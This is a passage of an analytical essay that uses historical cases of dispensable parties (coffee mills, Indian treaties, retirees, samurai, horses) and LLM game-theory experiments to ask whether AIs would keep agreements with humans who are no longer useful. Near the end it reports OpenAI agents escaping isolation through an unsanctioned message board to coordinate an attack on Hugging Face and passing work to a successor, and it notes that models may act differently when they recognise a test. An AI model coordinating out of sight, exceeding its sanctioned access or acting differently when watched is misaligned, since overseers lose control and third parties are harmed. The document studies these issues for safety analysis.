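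If the world price rises unexpectedly, a mill with a fixed-price contract can make more by defaulting and selling to someone else, while a mill whose price follows the market has no such reason to default. When the world price ended up 10% higher than futures markets had predicted, defaults on fixed-price contracts rose by almost 3 percentage points, but defaults on contracts that followed the market price didn't rise.

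Higher prices might also have forced mills to pay farmers more, so Blouin and Macchiavello looked separately at deliveries due after the harvest, when the mills had already paid the farmers. Mills were about 12 percentage points more likely to default on a fixed-price contract if delivery was due in the week after a sudden price rise than in the week before. Blouin and Macchiavello concluded that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to.

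Blouin and Macchiavello estimated that, for the median contract, staying on good terms with the buyer and the lender was worth 44% of the contract's value. A mill that had promised coffee for $100,000 would therefore deliver it unless someone else offered more than about $144,000. The data came from the lender, so they had to infer missed deliveries from late or missing repayments and similar signs. Serious repayment failures affected fewer than one in ten scheduled deliveries. Most mills kept their word in most years, as the theory predicts when temptations are usually small.

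Buyers who distrusted a mill tended to use contracts whose price followed the market. These removed the mill's temptation to default when prices rose, but left it exposed when they fell. For people who depend on an AI, the equivalent would be a claim that shrank whenever the AI found a better use for their land. The AI would have less reason to break such an agreement, but only because people had already agreed to give up what they wanted to protect.

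In all three markets, both sides still had something to sell, and a firm that lost one partner could look for another. Almost all the mills that defaulted were still in business years later. The studies therefore show how promises weaken as future dealings become less valuable, but they don't cover a party with no future value to anyone.

### Treaties with American Indian nations

The early United States had good reasons to negotiate with the Indian nations on its borders, because it had little money and almost no army, and Britain and Spain could use those nations as allies. The Independent Institute adds that the fur trade was profitable and war was costly. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, George Washington feared a war so much that he sent General Josiah Harmar to evict Americans who had settled on land that treaties guaranteed to tribes. Harmar evicted them,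 but more settlers kept coming.

Over the next century, these nations lost most of their value as allies and trading partners, and much of their power to resist. The political scientist Arthur Spirling studied how their agreements changed in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* (2014). He converted about 600 treaties and similar documents from 1784 to 1911 into machine-readable text, compared their wording, and placed them on a scale from mild to harsh according to what they required of the tribes.

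Spirling found that the terms of agreements with tribes became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. The terms changed little in 1871, the year historians had paid particular attention to, when Congress ended formal treaty-making and the president lost the sole power to negotiate with tribes. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, the exact institutions make little difference to the weaker side.

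*Raid or Trade* (1994), by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, studies the choice between buying Native American land and seizing it. According to a summary in Reason, *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The paper attributes the change to the standing army that the United States set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, settlers who tried to take land by force mostly risked their own lives or those of the local militia, so they had more reason to negotiate. Afterwards, soldiers did the fighting and taxpayers across the country paid for it.

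The terms therefore worsened about two decades before war became more common than negotiation. During those two decades, the United States still signed agreements but used its strength to get more from them. Wood's 1992 thesis, *The elasticity of force*, similarly finds that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. This fits Mohseni's point that a bargain can be peaceful and still leave the weaker side worse off than before the two sides met.

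The treaties can't show which loss mattered most, because the changes all came within a few decades. After the War of 1812, the nations east of the Mississippi could no longer count on British help, the eastern fur trade was shrinking, and a fast-growing settler population wanted more farmland. In the terms used for the harbour, g and c fell while S rose. Land values clearly mattered, though. Many Odawa and Ojibwe communities in northern Michigan avoided removal to the west, probably in part because farmers had less use for their land than for Cherokee land in Georgia. Spirling's scale also measures only what the treaties demanded, not whether the United States honoured them.

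The United States often broke its treaties with Native Americans once they had lost their leverage, but the written promises still had some value. When Congress ended treaty-making, it agreed to honour about 368 treaties it had already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override them. But in 1980 the same court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. In 2020 the court held that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in Oklahoma. By then, Native Americans were citizens with votes and lawyers, and many other Americans sympathised with them. A treaty can protect people long after they have lost their leverage, but only if later judges care about it and the people are still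 there to benefit.

### Workers past their most productive years

Many firms pay young workers less than they produce and older workers more, which gives workers a reason to stay and work hard. The higher pay later is partly a promise, often an unwritten one. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that some corporate raiders made money by breaking such promises. The old managers wanted to keep their reputation for honoring promises they had made, but a new owner had made none. Shleifer and Summers estimated that the wage cuts after the investor Carl Icahn took over the airline TWA in 1985 were worth more than the premium that shareholders received for their shares.

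One airline's case can't show how common this was, so Jeffrey Pontiff, Shleifer and Michael Weisbach (1990) looked at pension funds that held more money than the law required. Buyers took out some of the surplus within two years of about 15% of hostile takeovers and 8% of friendly ones. In those cases, the money averaged about 11% of the takeover premium. Hostile buyers did seem more willing to betray the trust of workers, but the pension money explains only a small part of why they bought companies. Jagadeesh Gokhale, Erica Groshen and David Neumark (1995) later found some evidence that hostile takeovers reduced extra pay and employment for senior workers.

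Retirees are a better test than older workers because they will never work for the firm again. American employers have often promised them a pension and health insurance. Since 1974, federal law has protected the pension benefits workers have earned, required firms to set money aside for them, and provided insurance if a pension plan fails. The law does not protect retiree health insurance in these ways, so a firm can usually cancel it unless a contract clearly says otherwise.

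Employers' pension promises have held up better than their promises of retiree health coverage. Firms have closed many pension plans to new workers, but they generally can't take back what a worker has earned. Among large employers with health plans, the share that also covered retirees fell from 66% in 1988 to 21% in 2023, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Rising medical costs and new accounting rules contributed to the fall, and some firms kept the coverage for people who had already retired. Retirees were no more useful to their old employers in one case than in the other. Pensions survived better because courts would enforce them and firms had already put money aside. Neither protection would help against an AI that could ignore the courts and take the money.

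### Owners who no longer had a function

Some groups kept living on rents or stipends after they stopped doing the work that had justified them. Japan's samurai are an unusually clear case. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that even the most skilled swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles and artillery. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 but kept paying samurai families hereditary stipends, which took up a large share of the state's budget. In 1876 the state forced them to exchange the stipends for government bonds. For most families the interest was less than the stipend had been, and inflation soon reduced its value further. The largest samurai rebellion broke out in 1877, and the conscript army defeated it.

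The samurai's claim to their stipends weakened once the government no longer needed them as soldiers, but they still got partial compensation. Many of the officials who cut the stipends were samurai themselves, and the government feared unrest. It also needed educated people to run offices and schools, and many samurai took such jobs.

Irish landlords did better. By 1900 many of them did little for their estates except collect rent, and their tenants were organised and angry. Under a 1903 law, the British government lent tenants the money to buy the land and paid landlords a bonus of 12% of the price. The landlords had allies throughout Parliament, especially in the House of Lords, and Britain wanted to end the conflict over land. Russian landlords also lived on rent, but the government that took power in November 1917 owed them nothing and saw them as enemies. It abolished their ownership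 immediately and without compensation.

How well each group fared in these three cases depended on its influence over whoever was redistributing the property. This is evidence against the idea that ownership is enough to protect people who have stopped being useful, but three cases chosen for their contrast can't establish a general rule.

### Retired and disabled people

Retired people in rich countries receive a large share of public spending, although few will work again. Carvalho argues that this is partly because every advanced economy built a welfare state to head off the threat of socialist revolution after industrialisation. Workers and soldiers posed that threat, but pensions also covered people too old to work or fight.

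The threat of revolution has faded in most of these countries, but the pensions remain. In the United States, votes explain this much more than the law does. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future Social Security payments, so Congress is free to cut them. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell showed that Social Security helped make older Americans politically active by giving them an income to defend and the time and money to defend it. Younger voters also have reasons to support pensions, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

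Where people have no such pensions, families usually support the old, but this support can fail when it is most needed. In *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005), the economist Edward Miguel studied murders in a poor rural district of Tanzania. In years of drought or flood, when incomes fell, villagers killed about twice as many supposed witches as in other years. Most victims were elderly women, and the killers were often relatives. Other murders didn't increase. Beliefs about witchcraft mattered, but so did the burden of feeding someone who brought in little. Miguel suggested that regular pensions could protect elderly women by making them a source of income for their households.

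In 1940 and 1941, Nazi officials murdered about 70,000 disabled patients from German institutions at gassing centres. They selected victims using forms that asked, among other things, whether a patient could do useful work. The patients couldn't resist, and the state treated feeding them as a waste. Relatives and churches objected. In a sermon in August 1941, Bishop Clemens von Galen warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers disabled in the war. Hitler stopped the gassings at these centres later that month, though historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less openly, by starvation and drugs, until the end of the war.

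Galen's warning used the same argument from precedent that Assadi makes about property. It persuaded many Germans because they could become disabled themselves and hoped to grow old. But he gave it after tens of thousands of people had been killed, and it didn't end the killing.

### Whether trade protects those with nothing to trade

Salib and Goldstein support their case for peace through trade with evidence about people. They suggest that gains from trade may explain why economically interdependent countries fight less than isolated ones, and why countries that respect minorities' economic rights tend to have less internal conflict.

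Some of the best-known evidence on countries comes from *The Kantian Peace* (1999), in which the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that, between 1885 and 1992, pairs of states that traded more relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes. They measured each pair's interdependence by the trade dependence of the less dependent state, since that state has less to lose by fighting. A pair therefore counts as barely interdependent if only one country needs the other. Their results give no reason to expect trade to protect a party that needs the other but isn't needed in return.

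They also found fewer disputes when one state was much stronger than the other. This may be because the weaker state gives in without a fight, so a low number of disputes doesn't mean it is treated well.

The closest case of a party losing its original use comes from the economist Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), which compares towns in South Asia. In medieval ports, Muslims had access to overseas trading networks that Hindus couldn't easily copy or seize, so both groups gained by cooperating. European competition later destroyed this advantage. Two centuries afterwards, between 1850 and 1950, the old ports were still about five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns, and they remained about half as prone until 1995.

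This is encouraging because it shows peaceful habits can outlast the trade that created them by many generations. Jha attributes the effect to local organisations and occupations that continued to connect the two communities. But they were still doing business with each other, so the ports don't show what happens when one side has nothing left to sell.

Jha and Moses Shayo tested a different mechanism in *Valuing Peace* (2019). Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects in the end, so the change came from having a stake in an economy that conflict could damage. An AI with savings might dislike war for the same reason, but this would not deter it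 from a quiet seizure that investors expected and approved of.

### Partners that became replaceable in nature

Biologists call a relationship that benefits two species a mutualism. Mohseni reports that each partner keeps the other cooperating by being able to withhold something the other needs, and that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

Soybeans feed bacteria in their roots, which turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some of the roots with air that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria there could supply very little. The plants cut the oxygen supply to those bacteria, which then reproduced only about half as much as the others. The plants responded only to how much nitrogen they received, even though the experiment, not the bacteria, had caused the shortage.

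Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's own DNA, and Mohseni points out that this put the host in control. Such unequal partners can stay together for a very long time, but the partnership can also end. Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016) that a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut has no mitochondria. It lives almost without oxygen, so it gets its energy in other ways. Its ancestors needed mitochondria to help assemble certain compounds of iron and sulphur until they acquired bacterial genes that could do the same job.

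Horses multiplied in the United States as the economy grew, because farms and cities needed their strength. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918, and growing their feed took more than a fifth of the country's cropland. Tractors and trucks then replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Farmers sold many for slaughter and bred fewer. The number of horses later recovered to several million because people enjoyed riding and keeping them. Horses owned nothing and had no say, so the survivors depended entirely on what people wanted.

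### What carries over to AI

The evidence from firms probably applies best to AI. A coffee mill owner who weighs an outside offer against future business is making roughly the calculation that Telser described, and an AI that cared only about its own goals would make it too. The AI might do so more consistently, because some mill owners presumably keep their word out of pride or friendship.

Evidence about pensioners and disabled people applies much less well to AIs. Their protectors were often their children, or voters who expected to need the same help one day. AIs wouldn't have human parents, and they might never expect to grow old. They might have learned sympathy from human writing or from their training, and if so, the history of retired people would be more relevant than the history of horses. But then people would be protected because AIs cared about them, and a self-enforcing agreement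 is supposed to work without that.

Human rulers have also never been able to do without people altogether. The Japanese government that dismissed the samurai needed peasants for its army, and employers who broke promises to older workers still had to recruit younger ones, who could see what had happened. Carvalho expects human-level AI and robots to end this mutual dependence, so that a country's output and military strength no longer depend on its population. Carvalho worries mainly about people who own AI and stop needing everyone else, and thinks they would have no incentive to pay for a universal basic income. The same reasoning applies to AIs that own themselves. For the most extreme outcomes, Carvalho considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism a better precedent than earlier waves of automation.

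That precedent may be too gloomy, because settlers wanted the particular land that indigenous people lived on, while AIs could eventually find most of their energy and materials in space. But it may also be too hopeful, since colonisers needed local guides, workers and converts for a long time, and indigenous nations could move, form alliances or fight.

Carvalho also warns that people may lose skills as AI improves. If students see little point in learning what an AI already does better, they will study it less and have fewer skilled people to learn from. Unlike horses, which stayed as strong as before when tractors arrived, people might become less capable just as AIs become less dependent on them.

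Speed is another difference. Tolerance in the old Indian ports developed over centuries, and American courts took about a hundred years to award compensation for the Black Hills. Both depended on habits or records passed down through generations while the weaker side survived. An AI population that replaced most of its members every year could lose such habits quickly, unless its developers or the AIs themselves took care to pass them on.

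## How AI agents behave when future dealings lose their value

Evidence about people, firms and animals can only suggest what AI agents would do, but researchers can test the agents directly. Most of these agents are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and act on written instructions. In a typical design, described in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), experimenters turn a game's payoff table into written rules, ask two models to choose, tell each what the other did, and repeat this for ten rounds. An agent that calculates as Telser described should cooperate less when another round becomes less likely, and defect in a round it knows is the last.

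### When another round becomes less likely

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the same payoffs as in the first section, so a trigger strategy can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5. The 24 players were two copies each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, and of two language models. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round. The researchers told the models this probability and asked them to maximise their total score.

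| Chance that the match ends after each round | δ | Can cooperation last in theory? | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | no | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when it had least to gain from cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Successful players were also copied as a tournament went on, so in the last row Gemini increasingly faced other defectors. Neither fact is likely to explain a gap of more than 90 percentage points.

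In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) took an experiment that Dal Bó had run with people for *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* and repeated it with six models.

| Description of the game | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% | 38% | 0% |
| 0% chance of another round | 9% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
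| 50% chance | 27% | 38% | 100% | 2% |
| 75% chance | 38% | 38% | 99% | 1% |

People cooperated about four times as often when the game had a 75% chance of continuing as when it had no chance, while the models' average cooperation rate hardly changed. Claude cooperated far more often when the instructions mentioned a chance of continuing than when the same game was described without one, even though the stated chance was zero. It seems to have reacted to the mention of future rounds without taking the zero chance into account. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, almost never cooperated, even when the chance of continuing was high enough to make cooperation worthwhile for both sides.

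*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gathers data from many experiments and finds that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but most cooperate only if it remains a good choice despite doubts about the partner. People therefore calculate imperfectly too, though they respond to the odds more reliably than these six models did.

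Newer models cooperate much more when they may play the same partner again. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and others in four games, and told each model to maximise its own points. In one-round games, the recent models nearly always defected, and the whole group captured only 7% of the possible gains from cooperation. With an 80% chance of another round against the same partner, the group captured 59%. But changing that chance to 70% or 90% in the prisoner's dilemma made little difference. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar limit in a repeated game of trust. For most models, cooperation was near its highest at a 92.5% chance of another round, and raising the chance further helped some models and hurt others.

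If future agents also react mainly to whether a relationship will continue, a human claim could survive a long decline in people's usefulness and then fail abruptly. At the harbour, an AI might keep paying the same rent while the dockers' contribution fell from 10 to 2, then stop when it recognised that it would never need them again.

### When the agents know which round is last

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports tests of 25 models in games that the instructions said would last exactly ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

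Affonso compares Gemini's behaviour to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described. In the harbour example, reputation-building protected the dockers' land only until the last year the dockers were useful.

Claude's behaviour is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not apply backward induction. It responded to its opponent's moves, cooperating 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection. Its opponents were fixed strategies, some of which defected often, so the 57% partly reflects how they played. Affonso also ran only one game for each pairing of a leading model with a strategy, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

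Cooperation does not collapse when the last round is hidden. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played fifteen rounds with no information about when the game would end, and cooperated about 89–95% of the time through the last round. This fits the earlier point that an unknown end date helps an agreement, at least when both sides are equally ignorant of it.

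Some models respond to the type of game they are in without accounting for what the last round means. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't contribute less in a round that the instructions identified as the last.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how the prospect of future rounds affects models' choices when the record of past play is the same. They showed small models from seven families identical records of earlier play, then told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a game about a shared resource, the models showed restraint in 44% of their choices when told the round was final and 59% when told another was likely. In a game about a shared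 fund, they contributed about 73% of the time in both cases, although keeping the money always pays more in a final round.

Liu and colleagues also compared each model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the resource game, the prospect of another round raised restraint by 6 percentage points before this training and by 25 points after all of it. Training can thus make an agent more sensitive to whether dealings will continue, which helps a partner who will be useful later but hurts one who won't.

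When copies of a trained model played each other for 200 rounds, letting them see the last forty rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by 8 to 11 percentage points on average. This differs from Telser's view that a rational party would ignore the past. Liu and colleagues suggest that one player's withdrawal may provoke another's, and that neither readily starts cooperating again.

### Partners who can neither help nor punish

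In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains that a dictator who cares only about money gives nothing, because the recipient can't retaliate. Like a dispensable party, the recipient has no leverage, so whatever the dictator gives must come from concern for the recipient or from a rule the dictator follows for its own sake.

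In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models an imaginary sum, usually $10, to divide. Most models typically gave away half, while people in such experiments give about 28% on average. A small version of Qwen 2.5 more often kept more for itself.

The generosity wasn't always stable. When Einwiller and colleagues replaced a short standing instruction with the longer one that DeepSeek uses for its own assistant, several other models gave away noticeably more. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout.

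Tewolde and colleagues found much less generosity than Einwiller and colleagues did. In one of their games, the first player can invest money, and the second can then share the proceeds, so that each gets 10, or keep all 20. The first player can't retaliate in a single round, and the recent models almost always kept everything. Einwiller and colleagues mostly told their models only that they were helpful assistants, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points. The studies also used different models, but the instructions probably explain much of the contrast.

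An agent that has learned to be generous would keep paying a pensioner who could do nothing for it, while one that cooperates strategically, for what it gets in return, would stop. The experiments suggest that the same model could do either, depending on its instructions. A company could therefore turn a generous agent into a strategic one without retraining it, by telling it to maximise profit, and the pensioner might not find out until the payments stopped.

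Only one of these experiments comes close to testing a partner whose contribution shrinks. In the shared-fund game, Liu and colleagues varied how much every player received for each unit that anyone contributed. When this return was 0.4 rather than 0.8, the fully trained models contributed 31% of the time instead of 42%. The rate for versions without assistant training fell only from 60% to 57%. However, the return stayed the same within each game, so no model had to respond to a partner becoming less useful.

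AI agents don't always help one another, even when they have nothing to lose. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 completed only about 15 tasks in a short collaboration in which agents lost nothing by helping. In a longer one, it completed 80 and needed fewer messages per task, which suggests that poor coordination had limited its earlier performance. An AI might similarly neglect people whose needs it could easily meet, without having decided to abandon them.

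### What competition does to generous agents

Payne and Alloui-Cros let the players compete for survival. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o-mini disappeared after two of the five phases, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. With a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o-mini's habit of cooperating helped it grow from two copies to three.

Tewolde and colleagues simulated a market in which users keep switching to whichever model earns the most points. This switching raised the models' share of the possible gains from 59% to 99% when they met the same partner repeatedly. When they met only once, it lowered the share from 7% to 2%, because users abandoned the more generous models.

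Competition therefore rewarded agents for treating useful partners well and removed those that were generous for no return. The same pressure would work against an AI that pays people a pension. Real companies, however, choose models for reasons a points total leaves out. Customers may prefer an AI that treats people kindly, but that preference protects people only while they are the customers.

### Joint enforcement and joint exclusion

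Tewolde and colleagues tested third-party enforcement by giving each model a new partner every round, along with the partner's record. The models captured only 32% of the possible gains. Extending the record to cover the partner's earlier partners should make it easier to tell a deserved punishment from cheating, but the models then captured 23%. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

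This is a bad sign for pensioners who would have to rely on one AI shunning another. Contracts worked much better, capturing 80% of the gains, but the experiment made the agreed payments automatically. AIs that enforced their own contracts couldn't count on that. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason tended to leave it to others to contribute to a common fund, even in groups that could punish those who held back.

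One result on whether AIs would treat people as outsiders is more encouraging. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points between other players. The agents favoured their own group over the other group of agents, but this bias vanished when the instructions said that the other group consisted entirely of people.

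The agents easily distinguished "us" from "them" but didn't use the distinction against people. This is evidence against the worry that AIs would naturally respect one another's claims but not those of humans. However, the agents were dividing points between others and gained nothing by being unfair. It is unclear whether they would still spare people if they could gain by robbing them, and there is little research on this. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls the study of how such agents form groups "conspicuously absent from the literature".

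AI agents have organised themselves outside the laboratory games. METR (2026) found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

The episode weakens the argument that AIs would find it hard to act together against people. An arrangement that isn't coalition-proof is in more danger if its members can find one another this easily. But the agents were all trying to beat the same test, so they had little reason to cheat one another. Their teamwork doesn't show that AIs with different goals could make and keep a pact.

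Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget was running out. It had almost no future of its own, but it still helped the project continue. An AI that behaves like this works to continue its project through successors more than to secure its own future, so it would have little use for a convention that protects those who are no longer needed.

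### From games to pensions

All the repeated games and dictator games used points or imaginary money. Giving away half of an imaginary $10 is easy, so it is weak evidence that an AI would give up land or energy it could use for its own goals. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) raises the further problem that the results may depend on details such as how the instructions describe the game, the player's character or the record of past rounds.

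The models were also trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues suspect is one reason the models did better in it than in less familiar games. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make memorised answers less useful by varying the chance of another round, but a model can still have learned from textbooks that players should defect at the end. A model that recognises an experiment may also behave as it predicts its developers would want, but behave differently when it controls something valuable.

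An accurate result for one model may not apply to the next. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so size may account for part of OpenAI's decline. A retired dockworker might make an agreement with a generous AI and a year later depend on a replacement that had never shown generosity.
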